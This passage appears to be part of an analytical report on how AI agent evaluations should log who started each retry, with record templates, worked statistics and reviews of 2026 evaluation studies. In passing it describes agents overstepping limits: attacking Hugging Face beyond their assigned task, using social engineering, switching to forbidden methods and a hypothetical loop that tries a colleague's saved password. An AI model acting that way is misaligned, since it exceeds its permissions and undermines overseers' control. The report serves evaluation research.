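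The reply is right about claims that something can happen. One well-documented case is enough to support such a claim, and it can justify tighter controls before anyone knows how often the thing happens. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out possible dangers, but they reject the idea that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence for the phenomenon itself. They use the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show cheating.

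They also argue that a model capable of harm but not inclined to it poses much less risk, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. The 2026 incidents make this less reassuring. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but hardly any held back because of it. In AISI's case, the agents had no specific instruction to avoid social engineering, so nobody knows whether a plain prohibition would have worked.

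The cause matters most when choosing a remedy. Suppose two systems each use a forbidden method in 20% of runs. In the first, the harness makes five attempts per run, and the model picks the forbidden method on 4.4% of attempts, with no knowledge of earlier ones (1 − 0.956⁵ ≈ 20%). In the second, the model makes all its attempts within one conversation and turns to the forbidden method after the permitted ones fail. The two systems are equally dangerous as they stand, but switching off automatic retries would cut the rate to 4.4% in the first and leave it at 20% in the second.

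## How should attempts and persistence be logged and reported?

Switching off automatic retries helps only if those retries were starting the attempts. Readers can rarely tell this from a finished log; the sales agent's three log lines, for example, fit four different histories. But the harness can record what started each attempt when it begins, with almost no overhead.

### A record for each attempt

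This record would settle the case in which the sales agent failed to reach the live database and then opened the backup:

```
run 17, attempt 2
started by:    harness
trigger:       rule "resend the step after a connection error"
in context:    original task only, without the error
sampling:      temperature 1, same model version as attempt 1
environment:   same workspace, no reset
means:         nightly backup
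result:        correct total, according to the grader
```

The change of method looks deliberate in the three-line log. The record excludes replanning, because the error never reached the model.

| Field | What it should say | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | The model, the harness, a person or a program the model wrote | Taking an automatic rerun for a decision to persist |
| Trigger | The rule, message or error that came just before | Treating a timeout, a stock "continue" message and a grader's rejection as the same thing |
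| In context | The full history, the error alone, a summary or nothing | Crediting the model with learning from a failure it never saw |
| Sampling | The temperature in use and the model version | Taking random variety for a change of plan |
| Environment | Whether files and services went back to their original state | Taking leftover work for improvement |
| Means | One entry from a list of methods | Counting a reworded command as a new approach |
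| Result | Success, failure, refusal or interruption, with the cause and who judged it | Blaming the model for a fault in the harness |

For the context field, a harness can store the whole input to each model call or a hash of it, a short code that changes if any character changes. Two attempts with the same hash had the same input, so the second began with no information about the first. Timing also matters, because anything the model does between the detection of a fault and the arrival of a correction can't be a response to that correction, even though it comes after the fault in the log. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model.

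Evaluators should list which approaches count as distinct before they read the logs. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a command with one extra option a repeat if it failed and a new approach if it worked.

Logs should record the cause of each failure because it often lies outside the model. Princeton found that its agent had failed every task with an `.xlsx` spreadsheet because the agent's environment lacked a piece of software. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which examined 23,186 tool calls by agents that build financial models, separately counts errors produced by the harness. Its archive keeps only the first 300 characters of each tool result, so some of its other error counts are minimums.

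When a client library silently retries a request, the harness can't record the retry, but the service that receives it can. In the evaluation suite built by Ye and colleagues, each simulated service keeps its own log of every request it receives. An evaluator who compared that log with the harness's record would find any request that arrived twice.

### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose two systems each get the same task in 100 runs, and every attempt has a 20% chance of success. In system A, the model reports failure and stops after each failed attempt, and the harness then reruns the task from scratch up to three times. System B has no automatic reruns, but its model chooses to try again up to three times in the same conversation. On average, both produce these totals:

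| Attempt | Runs that reach it | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 13 | 51 |
| 4 | 51 | 10 | 41 |
| All | 295 | 59 | 236 |

So about 59 runs succeed in about 295 attempts. The evaluator started 100 of those attempts by setting the task. In system A the harness started the other 195, and none came from a model choosing to persist. A press release about system A could still carry this headline:

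> AI agent refuses to quit: it tried again after 83% of failures, and two-thirds of its successes followed a setback

Both figures are correct, since another attempt followed 195 of the 236 failures and 39 of the 59 successes came after the first attempt. An accurate headline would be:

> Agent completes task in 20% of runs, or 59% with up to three automatic reruns

A full report needs the figures below. The observed numbers of changes are invented.

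| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20% | 20% |
| Success within four attempts, without any that the harness started | 20% | 59% |
| Success with harness-triggered attempts added | 59% | 59% |
| Further attempts, by who started them | Harness 195, model 0 | Harness 0, model 195 |
| Changes of means, against 105 expected from resampling | 107 | 150 |
| Number of runs | 100 | 100 |

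To calculate the second row, the evaluator grades what the agent had produced in each run before the first harness-triggered attempt. This works for system A because the model had already stopped. It would be unfair if the harness had discarded a failed reply before the model could react, so in that case the evaluator has to rerun the tasks with automatic retries off.

An archive can also hide whether a success came on the first attempt or a later one. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* analyses only each agent's final attempt at each task, which is reasonable for studying how agents use tools. But if system A's evaluator published only final attempts, readers would see 100 attempts with 59 successes and would not see the 195 earlier failures.

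#### How many changes of method would chance produce?

Sampling alone makes an agent switch methods often, so a count of changes needs a baseline:

expected changes = Σⱼ (1 − p(mⱼ))

The sum covers every failed attempt that was followed by another attempt. mⱼ is the method used in failed attempt j, and p(mⱼ) is the share of first attempts that used the same method. First attempts make a good baseline because they come before any failure and the evaluator has already collected them.

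If both systems choose among the sales agent's three methods, and each method works equally often, an attempt will use a different method from the last one by chance 54% of the time on average. About 105 of the 195 further attempts should then be changes, and the count would usually fall between about 90 and 120. System A's 107 changes are therefore no evidence that failure affected its choices. System B's 150 changes are good evidence that failure affected its choices, although a fixed rule of switching after any error could produce the same excess.

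The formula allows for the fact that methods that fail more often make up more of the failures. For example, when only the invoices can succeed, the chance of a change after a failure is 50%. The baseline has to come from runs of the same task, and five runs are too few to estimate it well. An evaluator with so few runs can call the model many more times from the starting context and record only its first choice of method.

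#### Runs as the denominator

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collected 800 runs containing about 73,000 tool calls. Suppose 40 of those runs each included one attempt to get round a restriction. That would be 5% of runs but 0.055% of tool calls. A company could make the problem look about 90 times smaller by reporting the rate per tool call, and could lower that rate further by using a harness that makes more calls. Counting every action in the numerator inflates the rate instead, as happened with the 19 actions in AISI's ten runs.

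Reports should publish counts alongside percentages. Princeton's first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton corrected it. Anyone with the number of successes for each task could have recalculated the scores.

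### What current evaluations record

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and released all the logs, the largest public set described here. They also used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of behaviour, including self-correction, failed tool calls and obstacles in the environment. When an agent fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during a run, it was 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

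This is useful evidence that recovery and success are correlated, though easier tasks could explain both. None of the six categories covers who started the next attempt. But the harness logs every call to the model, so other researchers could classify many of the attempts that way.

The search also revealed faults that were not visible in the scores. One published harness for a customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its prompt, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

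#### The same retry rule for every model

Ye and colleagues use the same retry rules for every model, so no model gets extra chances. But a shared rule can still change the gaps between models. With three automatic reruns, models that succeed on 20%, 50% and 80% of single attempts would reach 59%, 94% and 99.8%. The gap between the first two grows from 30 points to 35, while the gap between the last two shrinks from 30 to 6.

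Their tests also suggest that software should fill in the record's starter, trigger, context and settings directly, leaving a language model or a person to judge only the means. A language model that read the full transcripts and the grader's source code missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combined method found. When it was also given the services' logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Simple code that compared each tool call with a list of forbidden actions caught those 12.

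#### Disclosing the harness's settings

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card, a structured list of the harness's settings. It includes the retry policy, the kinds of error that trigger a retry, the stopping rule and how far the harness can roll back the agent's work. The card for one of their own harnesses lists three tries with growing pauses between them and a rollback of up to three saved states.

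To show that harness settings matter, researchers tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 software tasks, with two runs of each. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

The comparison supports disclosure but can't show that harnesses generally matter more than models. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so small differences between them were likely. Some of the ranking reversals they report depend on leads of half a point, or one result in 200. The fuller harnesses changed the context, tool descriptions and checks as well as the retry rules, so the effect of retries alone is unknown.

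A card describes what a harness may do, but readers also need to know what it did. System A's card would list up to three automatic reruns whether the harness used them 195 times or never. The example card also omits whether failed steps stay in the model's context after a rollback, which determines whether the next attempt could be replanning. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how often an agent recovers within 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps of a detected fault, though they didn't measure this in their own test. That rate would reveal much more about persistence if it were split by who started the recovery.

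#### Separating the sources of each event

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort log contents by whether the benchmark, the harness or the model produced them. They also warn that an agent may fail a task because of flaws in the benchmark. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, and removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

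Some of that rise may come from how they searched, because they based their criteria partly on tasks that almost every agent failed. Still, an agent that keeps failing a task with a wrong answer key may be doing the right thing each time. A claim that an agent got stuck should therefore include evidence that the task was solvable.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a tool from UK AISI and Meridian Labs for reading long agent logs, comes closest to recording who started what. It puts human operators' messages, sub-agent launches and context summaries on one timeline. In one example, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent tasked with producing a machine-learning paper received 57 messages from a human operator and launched 79 sub-agents. Anyone who reported that run as a single act of persistence would have to explain how much of it the operator had kept going.

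A new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages. The run had 129 phases over 580 outputs, so if the changes had fallen at random, about 30 of the messages would have had one that close. The 18 therefore don't suggest that the operator was steering the agent, though the comparison is rough because many of the messages came during a long set-up period. Pilditch and colleagues also present the 18 as a coincidence in timing, not as an effect.

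### When the model writes its own retry loop

The four possible starters don't always separate cleanly. Suppose the sales agent writes and runs this program:

```
for source in ["live database", "nightly backup", "invoices"]:
    try:
        print(total_sales(source))
        break
    except Exception:
        continue
```

If the first two sources fail, the services receive three requests by three different routes within a few seconds. But the model made only one decision, choosing all three sources and their order before anything had gone wrong. The program moves to the next source whatever the error is, so these switches aren't replanning, though the original plan may be sensible.

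When a model writes a program that runs a loop, the record should treat the whole loop as one attempt started by the model and list the later passes under it as started by the program. If the model then reads the output and writes a different program, that starts a second attempt by the model. A loop that sends one request 50 times also counts as one attempt, because the model decided only once to send them. If it had sent 50 separate calls, it would have had 49 chances to stop after a failure.

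Writing a 50-pass loop arguably shows more determination than sending two calls by hand. A report can allow for this by giving two totals, such as "12 further attempts started by the model, and 140 passes inside loops that it wrote". If a conclusion about persistence holds for only one total, the report should specify which one.

The timing of the decision matters most when a method is forbidden. If the third entry in the loop were a colleague's saved password, the model would have decided to use it before either permitted source had failed.

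Other shared cases need a rule as well:

| Case | Started by | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| The harness tells a stopped model to continue, and the model switches method | Harness | The model chose the new means |
| The prompt says never to give up, and the model tries again | Model | The instruction, under "trigger" |
| The model schedules another try for an hour later | Model-written program | When the model set the schedule, and what it knew then |
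| A lead model sends a second sub-agent after the first fails | Lead model | What the second sub-agent's context says about the failure |
| A person or another agent asks for one more try | That person or agent | Whether the model had already stopped |

These rules all depend on whether the model was free to stop, which it isn't while waiting for its own program to finish. For scheduled attempts, the scheduler's log alone isn't enough, because either the model or a developer could have set the schedule.

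### Cost and trade secrets

Most of the record takes little effort to produce, because the harness already has the information and each entry is only a few lines. Labelling the means takes more work. For the paper-writing run, Pilditch and colleagues had a model classify each of the 580 outputs five times, which required 2,900 judgements for one set of labels. The five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs, which shows that the labelling was fairly repeatable but not that it was correct.

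An evaluator can reduce the work by labelling a random sample of attempts. With 200 attempts, the margin of error on the share that changed method is at most about 7 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is more valuable than paying for extra runs. This is probably true for finding a faulty harness or a broken task, but less so for estimating how often an agent persists, since a few logs can't give a reliable rate.

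Companies may refuse to publish logs because they contain trade secrets, private data or test answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access. A company that does neither could still publish how many attempts its model started and how many its harness started, without revealing prompts or code.

Outside evaluators can avoid the problem by using an open harness, as Ye and colleagues do, but the results then describe the models in a harness that customers don't use. An evaluator who has to test the commercial product can still report its success rate for the model and harness together. If the company won't say which attempts its software started, the evaluator should enter "unknown" in that field and make no claim about the model's persistence.
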